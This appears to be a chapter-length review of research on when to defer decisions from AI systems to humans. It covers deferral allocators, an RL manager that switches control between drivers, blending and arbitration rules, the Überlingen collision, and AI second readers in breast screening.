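Even an accurate average error rate can hide large differences between cases. For example, a dermatologist might misjudge 45% of the quarter of moles she finds hardest and 5% of the rest, for an average of 15%. If a program has a 30% error rate on both groups, an allocator that uses only her average will send her every mole. An allocator that could identify the hardest quarter would leave those moles to the program, reducing the overall error rate to about 11% and saving a quarter of her time.

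Recognising those moles in advance is difficult. The dermatologist may know she is unsure about a mole, but only after looking at it, when the allocator has already used her time. A clinic could ask her to record her confidence on past cases and check it against the biopsy results, but her confidence may vary from day to day. Huang and colleagues note that human capabilities are hard to model because they depend on factors such as emotions and self-control.

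One person's answer is also a noisy measure of expert judgment. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) predicted the average reviewer score of conference papers from human judgments of ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. The predictions were off by less than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale when they averaged the judgments of all of a paper's reviewers, but by about 0.7 when they used only one reviewer's. An allocator trained on one answer per case could therefore learn the quirks of whoever gave each answer.

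### Limited time and changing skill

The cost c applies to each consultation separately and doesn't limit the total number, but a dermatologist has limited hours. If she can take only 15 moles out of 100, the clinic can rank the moles by the expected benefit of asking her and send her the top 15. This requires waiting until all 100 have arrived, which urgent cases may not allow. The clinic could instead raise c until about 15% of moles qualify on a typical day, but she would then have too much work on days with many difficult moles and too little on others.

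Her workload may also affect her accuracy. Suppose judging 50 moles a day instead of 20 raises her error rate from 15% to 20%. The program should then keep the middle group in the earlier example, where its error rate is 18%, even if asking her costs nothing. Mou and colleagues mention 2026 work by Zhang and others that models how an expert's accuracy depends on accumulated workload and learns a deferral rule with a limit on referrals.

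Mou and colleagues study expert drift, any change in an expert's accuracy over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their allocator uses the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right. They compared it with a standard allocator that ignores time.

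| Task | Measure | Ignoring time | Tracking the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, three annotators | Accuracy | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general drift pattern | AUC | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency-department pattern | AUC | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Abusive posts, three drift patterns | Accuracy | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

Tracking helped in every comparison, but the experts in the table were simulated. For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a study of radiology residents and exaggerated it to make differences between the methods visible. They also replayed 200 real answers from each of the three image annotators. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

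Most of the benefit on the image task came from learning when each annotator's accuracy usually falls. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A clinic whose staff tire at predictable times might therefore get much of the gain from a simple timetable. Feedback matters more when an expert departs from her usual pattern, for example because she slept badly.

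The allocator gets feedback only on cases it sends to the expert. If the dermatologist does badly one morning, it may stop sending her moles and then cannot detect that she has recovered by the afternoon. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback, which puts some patients at risk if she is still doing badly. A clinic could instead give her old photographs with known biopsy results, much as baggage screening systems insert images of fictional weapons. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use these records to monitor staff, and they say experts should still be able to overrule the model when it takes over more of their cases.

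### Why disagreement is a poor guide

It may seem sensible to send the expert the cases on which she and the program are most likely to disagree. But what matters is who would be right. For yes-or-no questions, the benefit of sending a group of cases to the human, before the cost of asking, is

share that only the human gets right − share that only the AI gets right.

The rate of disagreement is the sum of these two shares. In the first four-cell table of moles, they were 6% and 14%, so sending the dermatologist all 100 moles would add 8 errors. If the two shares were swapped, doing so would prevent 8 errors, but the rate of disagreement would still be 20%.

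Tan and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to decide which parts of a paper most needed human judgment. They used 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A language model rated all ten aspects of each paper, and a rule selected a few aspects for human judgment. In its simplest form, the rule ranks each aspect by

(how strongly the unpredictable part of the human rating affects the final score)² × variance of that part,

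where the unpredictable part is whatever the AI's ratings can't predict. Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1, and the AI always rates clarity 0.3 lower than humans do. The disagreement is large, but anyone can correct for it by adding 0.3, so asking a human is pointless. Suppose also that the AI rates the evidence in every paper at 0.6, while humans give half the papers 0.4 and the other half 0.8. The disagreement is only 0.2, but the AI's rating gives no clue about which papers have good evidence. A human should rate the evidence first.

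Human ratings of three aspects were nearly as useful as ratings of all ten. With GPT-5-mini as the AI, the average error in the predicted score was 0.475 using three human ratings plus the AI's ratings, and 0.481 using all ten human ratings alone. With the other two models, the error using three human ratings was within 0.013 of the error using all ten. Choosing two aspects by predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 larger than choosing two by the rule.

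The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: originality, significance and the strength of the evidence. A conference could therefore have used a fixed list, at least for these papers. A language model extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, and the same reviews determined the score that the researchers were trying to predict. When they took the ratings from one reviewer and predicted the average score of the others, adding human ratings of two aspects to the AI's ratings still gave 86% to 94% of the improvement from adding all ten. No reviewer has yet worked with the system, so it's unclear how much time it would save, especially since a reviewer has to read the paper to judge even one aspect.

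This system divides the work within a case, while an allocator assigns whole cases, and Tan and colleagues want a human to keep the final decision. Their results still point to a danger for any allocator that learns from past decisions. The rule never selected ethics for human judgment, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics and the ratings hardly varied. A rare ethical problem could be the most important thing about a paper, but the rule would leave it to the AI. Tan and colleagues recommend that the conference decide in advance which aspects a human must always judge. Having a human always judge ethics would add one question per paper and hardly change the accuracy of the predictions.

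## Handing control back and forth during a task

A conference can decide once that humans will judge ethics, but during a car journey the better decision maker may change from one minute to the next. A driver may see more than the driving system's camera in low sun, then miss a cyclist that the system detects at a crowded junction. An allocator can't respond to these changes because it assigns each case only once, but a manager can switch control between the driver and the system during the journey.

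*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) describes a manager that chooses whether a human or a driving system controls a car. Whichever is driving keeps control until the car breaks a limit on its speed or its distance from other cars. The manager then chooses who drives next, and it can keep the same driver, since the other might do even worse in that situation.

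The manager receives information only at the start of the trip, at each violation and at the end. It has no record of what either driver did in between or was trying to achieve, so it has to judge both drivers by where they take the car. Fuchs and colleagues designed it this way because nobody can measure exactly how much a person values gentle braking or a wide gap to the next car.

### How the manager learns

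Fuchs and colleagues train the manager by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as possible. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It gets no score for individual moves, so it has to play many games to learn which ones are good. For the manager, each trip is a game and each choice of driver is a move.

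The reward at the end of a trip is

(1 if the car reached its destination, otherwise 0) − tanh(scale × sum of each violation's frequency × its cost).

A speed violation counts for 5, coming too close to another car for 20, and a collision for 75. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows but never reaches 1, so every trip that reaches its destination scores above zero, and every other trip scores zero or less. Without this limit on the penalty, the manager might have earned more by letting the car crash early than by letting it finish after many violations.

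The published scale of 300 doesn't fit the formula as printed. Multiplying by 300 would make the penalty almost 1 after nearly any violation, so the manager couldn't learn that some violations are worse than others. The numbers make more sense if the formula counts violations and divides by 300. A trip with four speed violations and two close approaches then has a penalty of tanh(60/300), or about 0.20, and scores 0.80 if the car arrives and about −0.42 if it collides.

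Because the reward comes only at the end of the trip, every choice of driver along the way gets the same credit. A good choice can therefore be penalized for a crash that a later choice caused. Over many trips these errors tend to average out, and the manager learns how much reward to expect from each driver in each situation. The table gives an invented example for a car that has just come too close to another.

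| What happens next | Value to the manager | If the human drives | If the system drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car arrives with no more violations | 0.9 | 70% | 50% |
| It comes too close to a car again | 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| It crashes | −0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| Expected reward | | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The manager gives control to the system, although the human is more likely to finish the trip without another violation. The 0.5 in the second row is an estimate of what the manager can still earn after the next violation if it chooses well from then on.

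Fuchs and colleagues prove that standard learning methods lead to the best possible choices when the number of situations is finite. The proof doesn't cover their driving experiments, where speed and position vary continuously.

### Two drivers at a junction

The experiments used a simple two-dimensional simulator. The managed car had to turn left, turn right or go straight on at a junction without traffic lights, while two other cars crossed the junction. These cars gave way to the managed car only when they were following it. Each driver controlled only the speed, because the simulator kept the car on a fixed path.

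Both drivers were programs that followed the same kind of rules for speeding up and slowing down. Fuchs and colleagues made them different by limiting what each could detect. The program representing a human might be driving at night, when its chance of detecting another car fell with distance outside the headlights. Another version simulated a distracted driver and detected no cars. The program representing the AI might fail to detect cars of a particular colour, a simplified version of the mistakes that image-recognition systems make.

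Fuchs and colleagues compared the managed car with each driver alone and with a random manager, which in effect tossed a coin at every violation. They ran 250 test trips for each comparison, so chance could shift a success rate by about six percentage points either way.

In some teams, one driver made no detection errors. The manager learned to rely on that driver and did about as well as that driver alone. This result is a useful check on the training, but a company that already knew which driver was better could have given that driver control permanently.

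The manager was more useful when both drivers had weaknesses. In one team, the human drove at night and the AI overlooked cars of a certain colour. The human could see cars of that colour in the headlights, and the AI could see cars of other colours beyond the headlights' reach. The manager greatly increased the share of trips completed.

| Task | Gain over the better driver alone | Gain over the random manager |
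|---|---|---|
| Left turn | More than 175% | 187% |
| Right turn | More than 54% | More than 110% |

The paper's abstract and results section report different improvements, though both are large. The abstract gives the best result as about 187% of the better solo driver's performance, which would mean 1.87 times as many completed trips. The results section reports 187% as the gain over the random manager and more than 175% as the gain over the better driver, which would mean more than 2.75 times as many trips as that driver completed.

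The improvement was also easier to achieve because both drivers were too poor to use on a real road. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if the manager completed 2.75 times as many left turns as the better driver, that driver completed at most 36% of them. In the other team where both drivers made errors, the human again drove at night, while the AI's detection got worse with distance in every direction. The manager again did better than either driver alone.

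The manager was also supposed to keep interventions rare, but there is less evidence that it did. Fuchs and colleagues show how often violations occurred for only one team, the one with the distracted human, and say that the other results were similar. A low count can mislead, because a car that crashes early has less time to commit violations.

### What simulated drivers leave out

The experiments used a simulated human who takes over at once, so they can't show how well real people would take back control. A real driver who has been looking out of the side window might need three seconds to take in the scene. At the simulation's top speed of 9.5 metres per second, the car would travel more than 28 metres in that time.

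Even an instant handover may come too late. The simulated drivers try to stay at least 10 metres from other cars, and the manager's limits are similar. But at top speed, with the braking that the simulation allows, the car needs

9.5² / (2 × 1.8) ≈ 25 metres

to stop. If the manager steps in when a stationary car is 10 metres ahead, neither driver can avoid hitting it by braking. At the speed limit for left turns, 3.5 metres per second, the stopping distance is only 3.4 metres and a change of driver can still help. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive mistake often comes well before the collision. A wider limit would bring the manager in earlier, but it would also produce more interventions.

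Real drivers also change over time, while the manager's estimates assume that a driver behaves the same way whenever the same situation returns. A driver may get tired, or pay less attention after learning that the manager usually steps in. She may also refuse to give up the wheel, which the simulated human can't do.

The manager learned partly from trips on which it switched drivers at random, and some of those trips ended in crashes, so nobody could train it that way with a person on a public road. A developer would have to train it on simulated people and hope that real people behave similarly. Fuchs and colleagues leave tests with real users and more realistic simulators to future work.

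### Finding a path through a grid

An earlier version of the manager intervened much more often. In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (2023), by the same three researchers, pairs of programs had to find their way through a walled grid. The programs moved one, two or three squares at a time and differed in how often they made a wrong move. The manager chose between the two again after every move.

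For each move, the manager lost one point plus a penalty for the program it had chosen. When the team reached its goal, the manager earned 100 points minus the penalty. In one set of tests, the penalty was 1 for a program that moved one square at a time and 7 for a program that moved three. Over six empty squares on the way to the goal, the manager therefore lost 6 × 2 = 12 points with the one-square program and 2 × 8 = 16 with the three-square program. When the researchers swapped the penalties, it lost 48 points over the same distance with the one-square program and only 4 with the three-square program. The manager adapted to both sets of penalties and earned more than a manager that chose at random. The tests didn't compare it with either program working alone, so they don't show how much a team gained from having two members.

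In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) tested the newer manager on grids with added squares that ended the attempt in failure. Each program had its own level of caution, which determined how far it tried to stay from these squares. The manager intervened only when the team came within a set distance of one of them. A team's score was its number of steps plus the number of interventions, and lower was better. The best possible score was known from a shortest-path calculation.

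The table shows average scores for some of the teams, with the best possible score in brackets.

| Grid and team | No early intervention | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal route, no caution and high caution | 8.0 (8) | 9.5 (8) | 13.4 (12) | 15.0 (15) |
| Diagonal route, medium and high caution | 8.0 (8) | 8.0 (8) | 12.0 (12) | 15.0 (15) |
| Maze, no caution and high caution | 15.0 (14) | 15.4 (15) | 18.9 (18) | 21.8 (21) |
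| Maze, medium and high caution | 17.0 (14) | 17.0 (15) | 19.0 (18) | 23.0 (21) |
| Hallways, every team | 15.0 (15) | 15.0 (15) | 18.0 (18) | 24.5 (24) |

Most scores are close to the best possible. The largest gaps are in the maze, where the shortest route passes near a failure square. If both programs avoid that route, the manager can't make either of them take it. Similarly, if a human and a driving system both brake too late, a manager that can only choose between them can't make the car brake in time.

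All six teams had identical scores in the hallways grid, so it provides little evidence about how well the manager chooses. Every program could also reach the goal alone, so these tests measured efficiency and didn't show that a manager prevents failures.

### Comparing habits instead of waiting for danger

A manager could also respond to disagreement between the human and the AI system, before either breaks a safety limit. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) proposes a rule that compares the two sides' policies. A policy here is how often a side chooses each action in a given situation. For example, a driver who brakes for a rock in the road 90% of the time and steers around it 10% of the time has the policy (0.9, 0.1).

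The rule measures the gap between two policies by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. The entropy of a policy with probabilities p₁ and p₂ is

H = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂.

It is 0 bits for someone who always brakes and 1 bit for someone who brakes half the time. The divergence is the entropy of the average of the two policies minus the average of their entropies. If the system's policy is (0.8, 0.2), the average policy is (0.85, 0.15) and the divergence is

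0.610 − (0.469 + 0.722)/2 ≈ 0.014 bits.

If the system's policy is (0.1, 0.9), the average policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the divergence is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action.

Two thresholds on the divergence determine who acts. The AI acts if the divergence is at or below the lower threshold, and the human acts if it is at or above the upper one. Between them, a contextual rule applies. In the version that Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó simulate, the human acts with a probability equal to the divergence, so at 0.53 bits the human would act 53% of the time. The random draw stands in for a real person's decision to step in, which the model can't predict.

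The table below uses thresholds of 0.20 and 0.85, one of the simulated combinations. The fourth column gives the share of occasions when the two would propose different actions if they chose independently.

| Human's policy | AI's policy | Divergence | Proposals differ | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.014 | 26% | AI |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 50% | AI |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.53 | 82% | Human, 53% of the time |
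| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.92 | 98% | Human |

The second row shows a weakness of the measure. The two sides have the same habits, so the divergence is zero and the AI acts, yet their choices differ half the time. Comparing habits can't reveal a dispute about the rock now in front of the car, or what kind of dispute it is, such as whether the driver has seen something the camera missed.

The choice of thresholds matters a great deal. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó tried several values for the lower threshold, including 0.70. At 0.70, the third row would count as agreement, and the AI would act even though it and the human propose different actions 82% of the time.

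In the simulations, which used two situations, two actions and a simulated human, the two policies became almost identical after enough decisions. This result follows largely from how Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó update the policies, although they present it as evidence that the rule reliably aligns the human and the AI. After every decision, the AI's policy moves a small step towards the action just taken. The human's policy does the same, but only when the divergence is at or below the lower threshold. Once the divergence is that low, both policies move towards the same action, and each 5% step reduces the divergence by at least 5%. The divergence therefore stays at or below the threshold, and the AI makes every later decision in that situation.

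Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó call this arrangement "human arbitration" because the human keeps authority when the two sides differ widely. But in the long run, the simulated human copies the AI and never acts. The updates don't depend on whether an action turned out well, so the two could converge on a bad habit. A real driver might change her mind after seeing the system make a mistake, but the simulated human cannot.

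A working version would also need the person to keep indicating what she would do while the AI is in control, because the program can't compare policies otherwise. A driver, for example, would have to move the steering wheel and pedals throughout the trip, even while the AI is driving.

### Blending both inputs

If the driver is moving the wheel anyway, the car could use her input and the system's together. Engineers call this blending, a form of shared control in which the vehicle follows a weighted average:

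steering angle = w × human's angle + (1 − w) × system's angle.

The weight w runs from 0, which gives the system full control, to 1, which gives it to the human. Suppose that on a gentle bend the driver steers 4 degrees to the left and the system 6 degrees. With equal weights, the car steers 5 degrees to the left. Neither side has to hand over control, and a small error by either one is halved.

Blending fails when both sides have a good plan but the plans are incompatible, as when they want to pass a rock on opposite sides. Changing the weight may not help. Suppose that the driver steers 10 degrees left, the system steers 10 degrees right, and the car needs at least 6 degrees in either direction to clear the rock. With w = 0.7 the result is

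0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 degrees left,

and the car still hits it. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to a collision, although either driver alone would have been safe.

Choosing one input at a time avoids the effect of averaging only if each choice lasts. Suppose a program chooses at random ten times a second between the driver's left turn and the system's right turn, picking each about half the time. The car would twitch from side to side and travel almost straight ahead into the rock. The manager in the junction experiments is less prone to this because whoever has control keeps it until the next violation. A blended system could get a similar benefit by averaging only inputs that steer to one side of the rock, but someone or something would first have to choose that side.

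### When there is no time to decide

If the rock is one second away, neither a manager nor an arbiter has time to study the two plans, so the designers have to decide in advance whose input takes precedence. This rule also serves the purpose of a third party, but it applies only when the two sides conflict.

A mid-air collision showed what can happen without a clear rule. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system on the Tupolev ordered its crew to climb, while the one on the Boeing ordered its crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their system. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without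 knowing about the systems' orders. Both aircraft descended and collided just over half a minute after those orders, killing all 71 people on board.

The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, was conventional automation that did not learn from data. It used signals from nearby aircraft to calculate how soon a collision might occur, and applied fixed rules to choose a climb or a descent. The units on the two aircraft coordinated so that one would order a climb and the other a descent.

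Both the controller's plan and the systems' plan could have worked. If the Tupolev had climbed as its system instructed, the aircraft would have moved apart. If both crews had listened only to the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, because he had given it no new instruction. It would then have been about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev, which was at about 34,900 feet when they collided. As in the example of the rock, the disaster happened because each side followed a different plan.

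The Tupolev's pilots had to arbitrate between the controller and the system within seconds, without clear guidance. German investigators concluded in 2004 that the international rules and the operators' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had already nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's order even when a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

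Giving the system precedence made sense because its two units coordinate directly, while a controller works from a radar picture that is several seconds old and may not know what instructions the units have issued. But the coordination only helps if both crews follow their instructions, so every airline needs the same rule. The exception for danger lets pilots refuse an instruction that would endanger them, such as one to descend into a mountain.

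These reasons don't automatically apply to a driving system that has learned from data. A car maker would need to know how often the system is right when it conflicts with the driver in an emergency, and how bad each side's mistakes are. The maker could also give priority to braking, instead of to the driver or the system, so that the car brakes whenever either one signals it to. This is like ordering a biopsy if either the dermatologist or the program flags a possible melanoma, and it has the same drawback of false alarms. The car would sometimes brake for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, and risk being hit by a lorry close behind.

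## Human arbiters in medical screening

Breast screening allows more time for arbitration than avoiding a rock in the road does. Screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms to find cancers early. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) explains that two radiologists judge every mammogram in most organised European programmes. Each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In this system, called double reading with arbitration, a third reader or a panel usually makes the final decision if the two disagree.

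Programmes differ in who arbitrates and when. In Germany, a consensus conference of both readers and at least one head radiologist discusses every mammogram that at least one reader finds suspicious, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). In the Danish region that Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) studied in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the most experienced screening radiologist settles disagreements after seeing both readers' decisions. That radiologist may have been the second reader of the same mammogram, so the arbiter is not always a third party.

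Some centres arbitrate every proposed recall, even when both readers want it, because cancer is so rare in screening that even careful readers propose many recalls for healthy women. Elhakim and colleagues found cancer in about 0.8% of mammograms, counting cancers that appeared within two years. Arbiters at these centres can overrule two readers who agree, which the arbiter in the mole example could not do.

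Double reading also takes a lot of labour, which is scarce. The UK has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. Replacing one of the two readers with an AI system would remove the need for nearly half of the initial human readings, and the arbiter would then have to settle disagreements between a human and an AI system.

### Replacing the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this replacement on old cases with newly recruited arbiters. They selected 50,000 women from the records of two National Health Service (NHS) centres in London. They excluded 4,354 whose images the AI system couldn't process, for example because of breast implants, and 44 with unclear records. Medical histories showed which of the remaining 45,602 women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

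The study compared the two original readers' recorded decisions with an arrangement in which the AI system's decision replaced the second reader's for the same women. It kept each centre's arbitration rule. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case in which either reader proposed a recall.

Twenty-two readers from the two centres, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. They looked at the woman's mammograms, including any from the previous screening round, and then at the original readers' notes. In the AI cases, they saw the first reader's notes and boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, so they knew which cases involved the AI, as they would in practice. They also knew that no patient's care depended on their decisions.

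Google made the AI system and employs some of the study's authors. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public body, paid for the study. Google trained the arbiters with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases. It also used 10,000 other cases from each centre to set the threshold at which the AI recommended a recall, under rules the research team had agreed beforehand. The results therefore apply to an AI system that its maker has tuned to the centre.

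The table shows each arrangement's sensitivity (the share of women with cancer who were recalled) and specificity (the share of women without cancer who were not). The figures before arbitration count a woman as recalled if either reader recalled her.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
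| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The sensitivity of about 49% is low because of how the study counted cancers. Of the 723 women with cancer, routine screening had found 352. Another 136 had interval cancers, which were found through symptoms after a clear mammogram, and 235 had cancers that doctors found at the next screening round. Routine screening had missed all 371 of these by definition, so a system that reproduced its decisions exactly would have a sensitivity of 352/723, or 48.7%. Among the cancers that routine screening had found, sensitivity after arbitration was 92.3% with the AI and 92.6% without it.

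The choice of arbiter affects how many cancers are caught. In the all-human arrangement, the new arbiters dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers, even though the original process had recalled all of them on the same two readers' opinions. If Warren and colleagues had compared the AI with the original outcomes, they would have blamed it for losses that also occurred without it.

Overall sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher with the AI arrangement, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The study was designed to show that the AI arrangement was no more than five points worse, and the result was well within that limit. Five points would be 36 of the 723 cancers, while the lower end of the interval corresponds to about five cancers.

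### Half the readings, more arbitration

With the AI as second reader, people did half as many initial readings but arbitrated more often.

| | Centre that arbitrates disagreements | Centre that arbitrates every proposed recall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial readings by people | 46,038 → 23,019 | 45,166 → 22,583 | 91,204 → 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 891 → 2,158 | 2,558 → 3,125 | 3,449 → 5,283 |
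| Change in arbitrations | +142% | +22% | +53% |

The increase was much smaller at the second centre partly because it already arbitrated so many cases. Women whose images the AI can't process would still need two human readers, which reduces the saving in initial readings from 50% to 46%.

Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would save 40% of reading time, on the assumption that an arbitration takes five times as long as an initial reading. The AI saves 45,602 readings but adds 1,834 arbitrations, so the net saving is

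45,602 − 5 × 1,834 = 36,432 readings.

This is 40% of the 91,204 initial readings. But the centres already spend time on arbitration. Including that time raises the original workload to 91,204 + 5 × 3,449 = 108,449 readings and lowers the saving to 34%. A companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), makes the same assumption about time but includes arbitration and the cases the AI can't read. It uses a larger set of cases and estimates a saving of 32%.

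The estimate also depends on the five-to-one ratio, for which Warren and colleagues cite a 2005 study of older detection software. At ten to one the saving would fall to 22%, and at about 25 to one it would disappear. Some services let radiographers do initial readings but not arbitrations, so the work may also move to people who are harder to find.

### The cancers that arbiters dismissed

The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall afterward. The following counts, calculated from the published percentages, show where the AI's early advantage was lost.

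| Cancers | Total | Two human readers, before → after arbitration | Human reader and AI, before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by routine screening | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| Found at the next round | 235 | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 → 347 | 473 → 356 |

The arrangement with the AI detected 70 more cancers than the one without it before arbitration, but only nine more afterwards. A study that stopped before arbitration would have reported a large gain in early detection. The companion paper reports that AI raised the number of cancers detected before arbitration by 18% to 20%.

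The AI's early advantage was smaller than it appeared. The AI flagged 27% of women with interval cancers, but only 16% if we count just those whose cancer it marked in the right place. For cancers found at the next screening round, the figures were 29% and 15%. The AI also flagged 7% of women without cancer, so it would have flagged some women with cancer by chance. Some interval cancers may also have been too small to see at the time of the mammogram.

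The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 women who did have cancer. Routine screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. Radiologists and radiographers who took no part in the arbitration had marked where most of the cancers were, so Warren and colleagues could check the AI's boxes against these locations.

| Where the AI drew its boxes | Women |
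|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and in other places | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |
| Unknown, because nobody had marked the cancer's location | 9 |

In 36 cases, the arbiters were right that the marked area was harmless, but the woman had cancer elsewhere. The 24 cases in the first row are the clearest mistakes, because the AI marked only the cancer. In the 20 cases in the second row, the extra boxes may have distracted the arbiters or made the AI look unreliable. Across all 93 women, the AI drew an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

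Earlier mammograms probably also influenced the arbiters. They were available for 75% of the 93 women but for only about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Arbiters could see whether a suspicious area had changed since the last round, while the AI used only the new images. An area that has not changed in three years is usually less worrying, but in these women the comparison may have led the arbiters to dismiss a cancer.

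The arbiters were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated. This doesn't explain why they overruled it, because people who think an assessment is wrong will be dissatisfied with it. A more useful clue is that the AI showed boxes without giving a reason or a level of confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that it should show both, use earlier mammograms and draw fewer unnecessary boxes. They also suggest telling arbiters later which women turned out to have cancer. The study tested none of these changes. A second program could also score the disputed areas for the arbiters, a use that *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021) explored.

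The arbiters also dismissed the AI's flags for 2,307 women without cancer, sparing about 25 healthy women further tests for each of the 93 cancers missed. If the centres had recalled everyone in both groups, about 4% would have had cancer, compared with 20% of the women recalled after arbitration under the AI arrangement. By the programme's usual standard, the arbiters were right to dismiss most of the AI's flags, but they had difficulty telling which few to keep.

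The arbiters' overall accuracy is a poor measure of their performance. Of the 8,732 cases they arbitrated, 8,148 involved women without cancer, so an arbiter who dismissed every case without looking would have been right 93% of the time. Such an arbiter would miss every cancer but still score highly against the accuracy threshold for a useful arbiter, because that threshold treats all errors alike.

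### Whether arbiters discount the AI's flags

Arbiters may also demand more evidence before recalling a woman when the AI flagged her mammogram than when a colleague did. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports data on this from live screening in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel then discussed those that any of the three had flagged.

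| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases discussed | Share recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 of 263 (3.4%) |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 of 86 (22%) |
| Both radiologists | 629 | 57.2% | 9 of 360 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 38.6% | 61 of 244 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 137 of 400 (34%) |

The panel recalled women three times as often when one radiologist had flagged the case as when only the AI had, yet it found fewer than half as many cancers. This suggests that the panel was too ready to follow colleagues. It is weaker evidence that the panel should have recalled more of the AI's cases, because the panel may have chosen the 86 that looked worst, and the next 86 might have contained very few cancers.

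The third row covers the 629 women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. The panel recalled more than half of them and found only nine cancers. The lack of an AI flag was therefore good evidence that a woman was healthy. A panel that gave it more weight would have recalled fewer women but might have missed some of the nine cancers.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tried to determine whether people are influenced by knowing that marks come from an AI or react to the marks themselves. Four radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women. They saw marks from a first reader, which was either the AI or another radiologist, and made the final decision. In a random half of the cases, they were told which it was. Under the earlier test for a third party, the second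 readers were human decision makers, not arbiters.

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the marks came from the AI and in 13.6% when they did not. Knowing seems to have made them check more carefully. But they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, while they kept every cancer that a human first reader had marked. In six of the 13 cases they didn't know the mark came from the AI, so prejudice against AI can't explain most of these mistakes. The AI's marks may have been less convincing, for instance because its boxes were too large or too small.

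The extra checking didn't make up for the AI's false alarms. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read the mammograms first and 85.0% of the time when a radiologist did. These percentages may differ in routine screening, because 85 of the 220 women had cancer and the second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

### Using the AI only to request another look

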